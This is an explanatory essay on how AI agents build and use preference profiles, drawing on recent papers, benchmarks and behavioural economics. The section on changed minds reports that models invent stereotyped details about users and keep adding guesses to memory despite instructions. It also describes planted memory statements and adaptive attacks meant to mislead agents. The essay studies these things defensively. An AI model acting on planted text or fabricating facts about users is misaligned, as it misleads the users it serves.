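A language-model agent usually keeps its profile of a user as text. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude can check a directory of memory files before a task and write down what it learns as it works. ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from a user's past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may bring relevant details into new conversations. Users can read and correct a summary, which The Decoder reports covers categories such as work, hobbies and travel. But Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

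The language model reads the profile along with the user's request and picks an action that seems to fit both. A text profile can easily keep a conclusion and lose the evidence for it. If the file says only "prefers budget coffee", an agent that opens it next month can't tell that the preference was inferred from five purchases, all made before payday. A stored preference can also affect unrelated requests. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a note that the user likes a lively home full of people distorts the reply when she wants to buy something for her moody cat.

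When an agent has little record of a user's behaviour, it can fill the gaps with what it knows about similar people. This is a reasonable starting guess, but it can make the agent worse at recognising how a person differs from her group, even if it improves accuracy on average. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 people and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 55 questions about values. The details improved the average fit for five of the seven models. But for 83% of people, the best-fitting model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own were. When real members of the same group are compared with each other, the figure is about 50%.

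Replacing the list of details with a conversation reduced this effect from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1, but only from 83% to 72% for the best-fitting model. Most of these conversations were synthetic. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also warns that different signals of the same trait produce different results, so a test using only one kind of signal may mislead.

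Models also invent details about users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about a fictional user and asked for personalised writing and recommendations. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user were stereotypes or had no basis in the facts. The rate averaged 27% when the models chose a gift and 59% when they described the user's home. In a small follow-up with two fictional users, most models kept adding guesses to their memory, though the prompt had told them to preserve earlier entries. An agent that later reads this memory may mistake an old guess for something the user said.

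### How well models recover preferences

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which tests whether models can keep track of 20 simulated people as their circumstances and tastes change. PrefEval, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), tested ten models on conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The models often failed to recognise preferences and apply them unprompted.

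Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, made the test harder by hiding most preferences in everyday tasks. For example, a simulated user might ask for help with an email that happens to mention what she eats. Leading OpenAI models chose the right response from four options 37 to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 49% for preferences that matched a stereotype of the user and 33% for preferences that went against one. Accuracy was only 18% when the models had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, which is a serious weakness in an agent that also buys things for other people.

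Removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so the models' main difficulty seems to have been interpreting the evidence rather than finding it. A much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 55% using a readable memory of about 2,000 tokens. By contrast, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models got worse as conversations grew longer. They also got worse as hints became subtler, and had trouble applying a known preference to a new situation.

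All these tests used simulated users. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, instead collected four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 real people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They then asked 54 models to predict the answers:

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | – |
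| The full log of behaviour | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| The log, a personal profile and a vague summary of the survey answers | – | 73.2% |

Guessing would again score 25%, so the models scored almost ten points above chance with no information about the person, presumably because some answers are common. Several weeks of behaviour added another twelve points. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models infer preferences from behaviour, because about half the events in each log were synthetic and drew on the person's survey answers. Without the synthetic events, four representative models scored between 2 and 11 points lower when working from the log alone.

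Following a preference the user has already stated is easier than inferring an unstated one, and products are improving at it. According to OpenAI figures reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its accuracy about things that change over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores can't be compared directly with those from JARVIS-Bench, and neither test measures whether someone is about to need her savings. Still, models have shown nothing close to the accuracy that would justify an agent being 99% sure of an unstated preference.

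### Changed minds and planted memories

Even a correct profile goes out of date. Suppose an agent has recorded that a user wants her savings kept safe, and later reads that she now prefers shares. She may have changed her mind, mean only her pension, or be joking. The text may also come from a web page that someone wrote to mislead agents.

An agent has two cheap clues: how recently the user's behaviour or words supported the old preference, and which channel the new statement came through. For rules that use only these clues, Hossain and colleagues prove a limit:

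share of planted statements accepted + share of genuine ones rejected ≥ 1 − δ

The quantity δ measures how different genuine and planted statements look on the two clues. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if an attacker can imitate genuine statements perfectly. When δ is 0, no rule can guarantee a lower total error, meaning the share of planted statements accepted plus the share of genuine ones rejected, than accepting everything. In one matched set of test cases, δ was about 0.34, so the total had to be at least 0.66. A filter that trusted only the user's own channel was right at that limit, accepting 21% of planted statements and rejecting 46% of genuine ones.

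Using the full history can help only against an attacker with a fixed strategy, for example by showing that the user has switched between the same two preferences before. When attackers instead adapted their wording using CAPTURE's published model weights, their success rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The simple filter let through 22.1% of these attacks, which was not a statistically significant difference, but its responses followed only 74% of genuine updates, compared with 84% for CAPTURE.

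Asking can beat the limit because it gives the agent new information, as long as the drawbacks of asking are small enough and the answers are reliable enough. If asking is as bad as a 5% chance of error and users answer wrongly 8% of the time, the agent should ask when it is less than 87% sure. Hossain and colleagues' proof assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the answer. They also admit that the proof is close to circular, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user would confirm.

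The measured benefit of asking was modest. When a simpler memory system was allowed to ask a question about once in twelve turns, successful attacks fell from 34.8% to 30.5%. Another test replayed the histories of 40 real users with planted statements added. In that test, 12% of attacks succeeded against CAPTURE, compared with 28% against the simpler system without questions, but every question received a correct answer from the users' stored labels.

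CAPTURE also handles ordinary change by letting different kinds of belief fade at different speeds. Without new support, and before a learned adjustment, its confidence halves in about ten weeks for a lasting value, about a week for a preference tied to one context, and about a day and a half for a passing goal. If it stored the cheap coffee as a passing goal, the belief would fade soon after payday, but if it stored the coffee as a lasting value, it could still be recommending the £3 bag weeks later. The five purchases don't show which classification is right, so the agent has to wait to see what she buys after payday, or ask her.

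## How agents choose questions, and what asking does to users

An agent that has decided to ask the user about her £5,000 still has to choose a question. It could ask when she will need the money, who it is for, or what she has in mind. The standard method scores each question by how much its answer is likely to narrow down what she wants.

### Expected information gain

As in Dong and colleagues' method, the agent gives a probability to each aim the user might have and predicts how she would answer each question under each aim. From these predictions, it works out how likely each answer is and which aims would still be plausible afterwards. It then asks the question that it expects to leave the least uncertainty, rather than weighing benefits against drawbacks as their method does. *CLARINET* (2024), which asks questions to work out which item a user is searching for, makes the predictions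 by having a small language model answer every question for every candidate item.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each aim. It is zero when the agent is sure and one bit when two aims are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is then:

EIG(q) = H − Σ p(a) · H(a)

H is the current entropy, p(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(a) is the entropy remaining after that answer. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also credits this measure to Lindley.

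Suppose the agent can think of four uses for the £5,000: a deposit on a flat this spring (10%), her sister's wedding this summer (10%), the user's own retirement (40%) and her daughter's university fees in ten years (40%). Its uncertainty is 1.72 bits. If she answers truthfully, three possible questions compare like this, with the value in pounds worked out from the same returns as before:

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of the question |
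|---|---|---|
| Is the money for you or for someone else? | 1.00 bit | £0 |
| Will you need it within a year? | 0.72 bits | £160 |
| What is it for? | 1.72 bits | £160 |

A yes-or-no question gains the most information when the two answers are equally likely. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes an image search system that also favours questions that split the candidates into balanced groups. Asking who the money is for splits the four aims in half, so it gains more information than asking about the next year. But whichever answer she gives, the chance that she will need the money early is still 20%, and the agent would choose savings. The question about the next year is less informative, but its answer can change the agent's choice. The agent would learn everything from the open question, but that question is worth no more in pounds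 than the one about the next year and takes more effort to answer.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that an agent that tries only to reduce its uncertainty may ask questions that don't help it find the best way to act. In the paper's method, the agent first identifies the courses of action that could still be best, then asks the questions that give it the most information about how their results differ.

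Some recent methods also limit what they try to learn. *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions for what they reveal about the answers it will later predict. It stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of what the best first question offered. *GUIDE* (2026) compares kinds of question, such as a choice between two options or a request for a rule, by how much each should reduce uncertainty about how the user ranks the options.

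### Letting a language model ask

These calculations need a list of possible aims, which is hard to draw up for a request as loose as "find me something to read". In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) skipped the calculation and told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, an approach they called Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE).

The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles they would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked them yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article test some labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

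The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs on all three subjects, though the test on stealing bread was too small to rule out chance. Across all question types, GATE did better than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People may find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule they are applying.

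### Two methods from June 2026

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to approximate the formula, because an agent can't calculate it exactly for every goal a customer might have and every way she might phrase an answer. The model followed an agent that served simulated retail and airline customers, and after each of the agent's actions it either asked the customer a question or stayed silent. In training, a question gained points if the answer raised the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal, and lost points if the answer lowered it. Silence scored zero. The simulated customer gave details only in reply to a specific question, so the model could not do well by asking "Can you tell me more?"

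Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task in the same role, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. As the limit on questions was raised, success improved up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

One of the agents could gain little by asking questions. It completed 15.4% of tasks when the request was vague and only 18% when Deng and colleagues gave it the customer's full request at the start, so most of its failures had a cause other than missing information.

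An agent's confidence score may be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the user has left at least one detail open, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next step will help. The agent asks the user whenever request uncertainty is 0.5 or more. In the £5,000 example, doubt about which fund charges least would lower action confidence, while doubt about what "put to work" means would raise request uncertainty and lead the agent to ask.

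To test this in a shopping simulation and a household one, Matsnev made half the requests vague by removing details. The agents' F1 scores combine the share of vague requests they asked about with the share of their questions that concerned vague requests, and a perfect score is 1. On the household tasks, average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But results varied widely by model. In the shopping simulation, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.15, because GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten vague requests.

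Adding the second number also slightly lowered average task success across all the tests, from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0%. In cases where only the two-number method failed, the agent had often used up its reasoning on whether the request was vague and given little thought to the task.

### Asking first and learning from corrections

Neither method saves the user's answers for the next task. PAHF, a system presented in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), keeps them in a lasting memory. When a request is ambiguous, the agent checks its notes about the user. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks, saves the answer and then acts. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it and the agent revises its notes. In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate for her favourite drink and learns that it is Coke. The next day it brings her a Coke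 when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is tired. Later she switches to coffee when she is tired, and she corrects the agent again when it brings her tea.

Liang and colleagues prove that an agent needs both questions and corrections. If it never asks before acting, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. If each question divides the possibilities evenly among m answers, asking k questions reduces the chance of a mistake to at most 1 in mᵏ. Two questions with four answers each, for example, reduce it to at most 1 in 16. But questions don't help when a preference changes and the agent has no reason to doubt its notes. Without corrections, it would keep making the same mistake. In their model, one correction after each change is enough.

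They tested agents running on GPT-4o with 40 simulated users in household tasks and 20 in online shopping, where the agent had to choose one of three products or none. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test with no feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. These are the success rates:

| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
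|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, although it also prevented many early mistakes while the agents were learning. In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all, because it was confident in its notes and no longer saw a reason to ask.

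These scores probably understate the value of asking questions before consequential purchases, because the tests count every mistake equally, even though a correction to a share purchase can come too late.

### Users who have no preference yet

All these methods assume that the user knows the answer, but she may not. Someone who has never owned shares can't say how she would feel if they lost a fifth of their value, and a first-time buyer of hiking boots may not know that tread depth matters. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who can state only the aims they have already discovered, and who discover others when the assistant's replies touch on them.

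In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use a scheme from economics to divide a product's features into three kinds. A shopper can state her preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She has to see examples first for an "experience" feature, and she needs an explanation for a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. When they asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one. Examples then enabled people to state a preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did so in 75%. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain.

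They turned this into a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. An agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by that point. The pair succeeds if she picks the item the real customer behind the simulation bought or rated highly.

The best scores among the five models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, were 56% for clothes (GPT-5.2), 46% for films and 20% for books. The agents could search well enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 28% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% with shoppers who could answer any question and 28% with more realistic shoppers.

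According to Saracay and colleagues, the main problem was that the conversations taught shoppers too little about what they wanted. No model brought out more than 54% of a shopper's preferences on average, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, a fifth of them to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly. The agents also showed examples but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers substituted complete descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two models access to the shopper's past ratings did not help them significantly.

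One result supports leaving the final choice to the user. Shoppers who had complete descriptions and fully formed preferences picked the right item more often than the agent ranked that item first.

An agent might therefore do better to tell the user how far the fund fell in its worst year than to ask about her "attitude to risk". But CoShop can't test whether an explanation is fair, because each shopper's preferences are fixed in advance by the item she is supposed to want. An agent can't talk her into wanting a different item, as it could with a real person.

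### How wording, order and defaults steer answers

People can give opposite answers to two questions that should be equivalent. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes experiments by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* gives the example of a patient who chooses surgery over physiotherapy but would pay more for physiotherapy. An agent booking treatment for this patient would choose surgery if it asked "Which do you prefer?" but physiotherapy if it asked "How much would you pay for each?"

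Smaller changes in wording may matter too. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that asking people which option to choose doesn't always lead to the same result as asking which to reject. *How to reveal people's preferences*, which compares ways of measuring attitudes to risk, lists the difference between gains and losses as one source of bias. An agent could ask the user whether she would accept losing £1,000 of her £5,000 in a bad year, or whether she would be content to keep £4,000. She might answer the two questions differently, even though they describe the same outcome.

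The order of questions can matter as well as their wording, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and so can the order of options. Saracay and colleagues shuffled the recommended items in CoShop because even a simulated shopper might favour a particular position in the list.

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* gives two well-known examples: more people are organ donors where they have to opt out than where they have to opt in, and employees are more likely to have a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically. If an agent writes "I'll buy the index fund unless you object", some users will end up with the fund because they never replied.

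Researchers disagree about how strongly such techniques work in general. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed many studies of "nudges", which include defaults, and found no evidence of an overall effect after adjusting for journals' preference for positive results. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also doubt that the effects are large and consistent. Some kinds of nudge could still work well even if the average effect is negligible, so a developer would need to test the agent's own questions.

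In GATE, people whom GPT-4 had questioned judged the test cases much as people who had written a paragraph did, so the questions don't seem to have shifted their views. But GPT-4 wasn't trying to sell them anything, and the result may not hold for agents that are.

A shop's defaults can also influence the agent before it asks the user anything. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents operating a shopping page took the preselected product about 92% of the time, or 86% with more reasoning. An unbiased agent would have taken it about half the time. If the user then sees only the agent's suggestion, even a neutrally worded question will reflect the shop's bias.

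### How many questions people will answer

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), crowd workers answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, and half said they would be willing to answer six to ten. They were study participants who had just read a description of the product they were supposed to find, so someone shopping for an everyday item like toothpaste will probably lose patience sooner.

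An agent learns little from a question the user ignores. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights a question's expected information gain by the chance that people will answer it. The method estimates that chance from how often people answered earlier questions with the same number of options. Suppose the user would certainly answer "Will you need it within a year?" but has only a 40% chance of answering "What is it for?" The open question's weighted gain is then 0.69 bits instead of 1.72, just below the simpler question's 0.72.

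### Less checking after a question

Even questions that people like can have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. Each person worked through three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, having a smart lock installed, visiting New York, finding a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half the participants two clarifying questions before it answered, and gave the rest an answer straight away.

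Each scenario came with fixed requirements, and two of the three answers each person saw broke one of them. The answers always respected the preferences that participants had just given. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock herself. If she says yes, it recommends a lock that she can install but that takes two weeks to arrive, when she needs it within one. The study therefore doesn't show how people react when an assistant asks about a preference and then ignores it.

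People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted 60% of the replies without changes, compared with 46%. They accepted 52% of the replies that broke a requirement, compared with 39%. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, but they didn't trust it significantly more in general.

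Some of this extra acceptance is harmless, because the assistant had fitted its replies to people's answers and they had less reason to ask for changes on grounds of taste. The more worrying result is that participants who answered questions accepted 60% of the replies when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, but 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23% of cases, compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel part of a decision is settled once they have discussed it. Another possibility is that a paragraph reflecting their own choice looks right at a glance, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants didn't have to live with the result, and people might check more carefully when the money is their own.

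The same thing could happen with the £5,000. An agent asks the user whether she prefers low charges or an ethical fund. She chooses low charges, and it proposes a cheap fund that takes three months to return her cash. The proposal matches her answer, so she may not notice the delay. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a decision they have asked about, and direct users back to the requirements that matter most. The agent could show the three-month wait next to the "buy" button and ask whether she can manage without the money for that long.

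## How well inferred preferences match what people say they want

Suppose the user says she is happy to take risks with her £5,000, but she has left it in a savings account for eight months. What she says suggests she would want shares, although her behaviour suggests she prefers savings. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether to trust what people say they want (stated preferences) or what they choose (revealed preferences), and there is good evidence that either can mislead.

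### The case for choices and the case against

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economics would need no claims about what goes on in people's minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was highly influential, but most economists tend to treat a preference as something mental that choices give evidence about. Some economists still hold a strong version of his view. Hausman (2012), a critic, quotes the economists Gul and Pesendorfer as saying that "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing in the standard approach.

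The main argument for trusting choices is that people give something up to make them. Someone who buys the £6 coffee gives up £6, which she doesn't have to do to say she prefers it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues explain in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008) that economists have traditionally dismissed what people say as "cheap talk" for this reason. People can also choose well without being able to explain how, like the participant in the GATE study who wrote one rule for email addresses and then applied another.

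If choices are the only evidence of what someone prefers, they should at least be consistent. A person who picks one thing over another shouldn't pick the second when both are available again. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts the economist Amartya Sen's counterexample to this test. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. An observer who knows about table manners sees no inconsistency, but her choices alone don't show that manners were the reason.

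Sen had made a broader objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he asks whether a single ranking can represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone sick, her concern for the victims is sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is commitment. A choice she makes out of commitment no longer shows what is good for her. A user who always takes the train because she wants to cut her emissions may not enjoy train journeys. An agent that inferred that she loves trains might book her a slow scenic route when a faster train was available.

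Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that people's choices reveal from "normative" preferences, which represent their actual interests. Choices reflect those interests but also mistakes, impulses, inattention and inertia. For example, some American workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, which looks like a taste for risk. But in surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so the choice may show only that they have misjudged the risk.

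Inertia can have a very large effect on whether people join a retirement plan. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how new employees joined their retirement savings plans. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Laibson (2010) gives participation rates for a typical firm a year after employees are hired: 40% if they have to sign up, 50% if signing up takes one tick in a box, 70% if they have to make a choice, and 90% if enrolment is automatic. Laibson asks which of these rates shows what employees want. An agent that had seen only the 40% rate would conclude that most employees don't want a pension.

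### What people look at and what they want to see

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the algorithm's selections with users' own ratings. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

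Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when its algorithm chose what they saw, but the algorithm gave them little more of what they said they wanted. On average, users rated its selections 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, a very small difference relative to how widely the ratings varied. They rated its political selections 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets also left them feeling angrier.

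Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content. But almost all the reduction in partisan content came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People who choose their own news may therefore choose to hear less from the other side.

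The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and some may have tired of rating twenty tweets in a row. The simulated timeline could use only those twenty or so tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked. For a shopping agent, the audit gives more reason to be wary of browsing history than of purchases, since lingering on a page takes far less commitment than buying what is on it.

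### Chips and salad

Companies might favour engagement over users' wishes because engagement sells advertising. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company that cares only about its users' happiness can do the same. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right.

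In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a planning side. She watches a series of videos, each worth v on average to her planning side for as long as she is interested. The time she spends on each one would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each video there is a probability q that she is still interested. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one, whatever her planning side wants. The average number of videos she watches, T, and the average benefit to her planning side, S, are:

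T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when she is still interested, and the second covers the time when she would rather have left. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.4, W is 1 and q is 0.8. Making the videos more compulsive, without making them any better, has these effects:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
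|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw only the middle column would think it was doing well until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the value of p that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit. The company can't detect the problem from viewing time, because better videos would increase it too. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.83, she would also watch six videos, but they would be worth 2.4 to her instead of 1.

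Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's real wishes are those of the planning side, but someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos could reasonably disagree. In their model, an appeal to impulse isn't always harmful, because users can benefit from more compulsive videos, up to a point, if those videos are also more enjoyable.

In the model, a user's planning side decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence of what she values than the time she spends there. Similarly, a shopping list she writes on Sunday may be better evidence than the crisps she orders at eleven at night. An agent that saw five such orders and added crisps to the weekly shop would make it easier for her to act on an impulse she may not endorse.

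### Presents as a test of inference

People who buy presents spend money on someone else's behalf and guess what that person would like. They have often known the recipient for years, so how well they guess gives some idea of what good inference can achieve.

In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), Waldfogel asked 86 Yale students what their presents had probably cost and how much they would have paid for them, ignoring sentimental value. The average student valued the presents at 66% of their cost. In a second survey, 58 students said how much cash they would consider as good as each present, and the average rose to 87%. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel put the true figure between the two.

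The second survey also recorded who gave each present:

| Giver | Value of non-cash presents, as a share of price | Share of presents given as cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| Partner | 91.7% | 0% |
| Parent | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 64.4% | 14.3% |
| Grandparent | 62.9% | 42.3% |

The figures for friends and partners are uncertain, since the table includes only eight presents from partners and the values of friends' presents varied widely. But grandparents clearly guessed worse than parents, and many seem to have known it, because they gave cash and let the student choose. Aunts and uncles guessed about as badly as grandparents but gave cash far less often. An agent that asks the user when its estimate is poor is acting much like the grandparents who gave cash.

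Other researchers disputed that presents lose value at all, and *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009) reviews the argument. In 1996 Solnick and Hemenway asked Harvard staff, graduate students and members of the public how much money would have made them "equally happy". The answers averaged more than twice the presents' cost. Waldfogel objected that they had asked about only three presents per person, which were probably favourites, and in a new survey he found that recipients valued their presents at 93% of cost. In 2000 Ruffle and Tykocinski found that people named larger sums when the question mentioned being "equally happy" than when it mentioned being "indifferent".

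Principe and Eisenhauer suspected another source of error, because earlier studies had relied on recipients to guess the prices. They had 105 students look up what their presents cost or ask the giver. The guesses averaged $228, close to the true average of $225. Recipients valued the presents at about 93% of the price but gift cards at only 86%, even though a card leaves the recipient some choice.

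Price may be the wrong measure, since people often value what they buy for themselves at more than they paid. In *Does consumer irrationality trump consumer sovereignty?* (2005), Waldfogel found that people's own purchases gave them 10 to 18% more value per dollar than presents did. On those figures, £100 that someone else spends on a present is worth as much to the user as £85 to £91 that she spends herself. She might accept that loss on toothpaste to avoid having to remember to buy it. The finding also supports the economists who trust choices, because people seem to know things about their own tastes that even their families don't.

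### Answers that don't match behaviour

Most of these estimates depend on recipients' answers to survey questions, which can be unreliable. Principe and Eisenhauer describe a 1998 experiment in which List and Shogren used an auction to find out how much 36 students really valued their presents. The students' survey answers were on average 27% lower than the auction values. The survey answers implied that the presents were worth less than they had cost, while the auction values were 21 to 35% above cost.

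Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. People usually overstate how much they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that measured both imagined and real payments. The median ratio of imagined to real payments was 1.35, and some were much higher. At that ratio, a user who tells an agent she would spend £135 on boots would actually spend £100.

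People are also poor judges of what they will do. At one company in Beshears and colleagues' review, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, and almost none of them did. They need not have been lying. Suppose a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, and an investment costs her 4 units of effort now and brings her 6 units of benefit later. When she thinks about it in advance, both are in the future, and it looks worth doing:

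−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

On the day itself, the effort counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She therefore plans to invest and then puts it off. Beshears and colleagues point out that her plan and her actions give two competing sets of revealed preferences, so her choices can't show which set should count.

Attitude to risk matters most for the £5,000, and people often answer the same question about it differently on different occasions. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,712 American households in which the same person chose one of four levels of financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. In 41% of them, the person chose a different level the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. Some people may really have changed their minds because of the 2008 financial crisis.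 But in a laboratory study with no crisis between the two tests, a third of 109 people moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 after six months. If an AI adviser bases a portfolio on one such answer, its advice will depend partly on when the client was asked.

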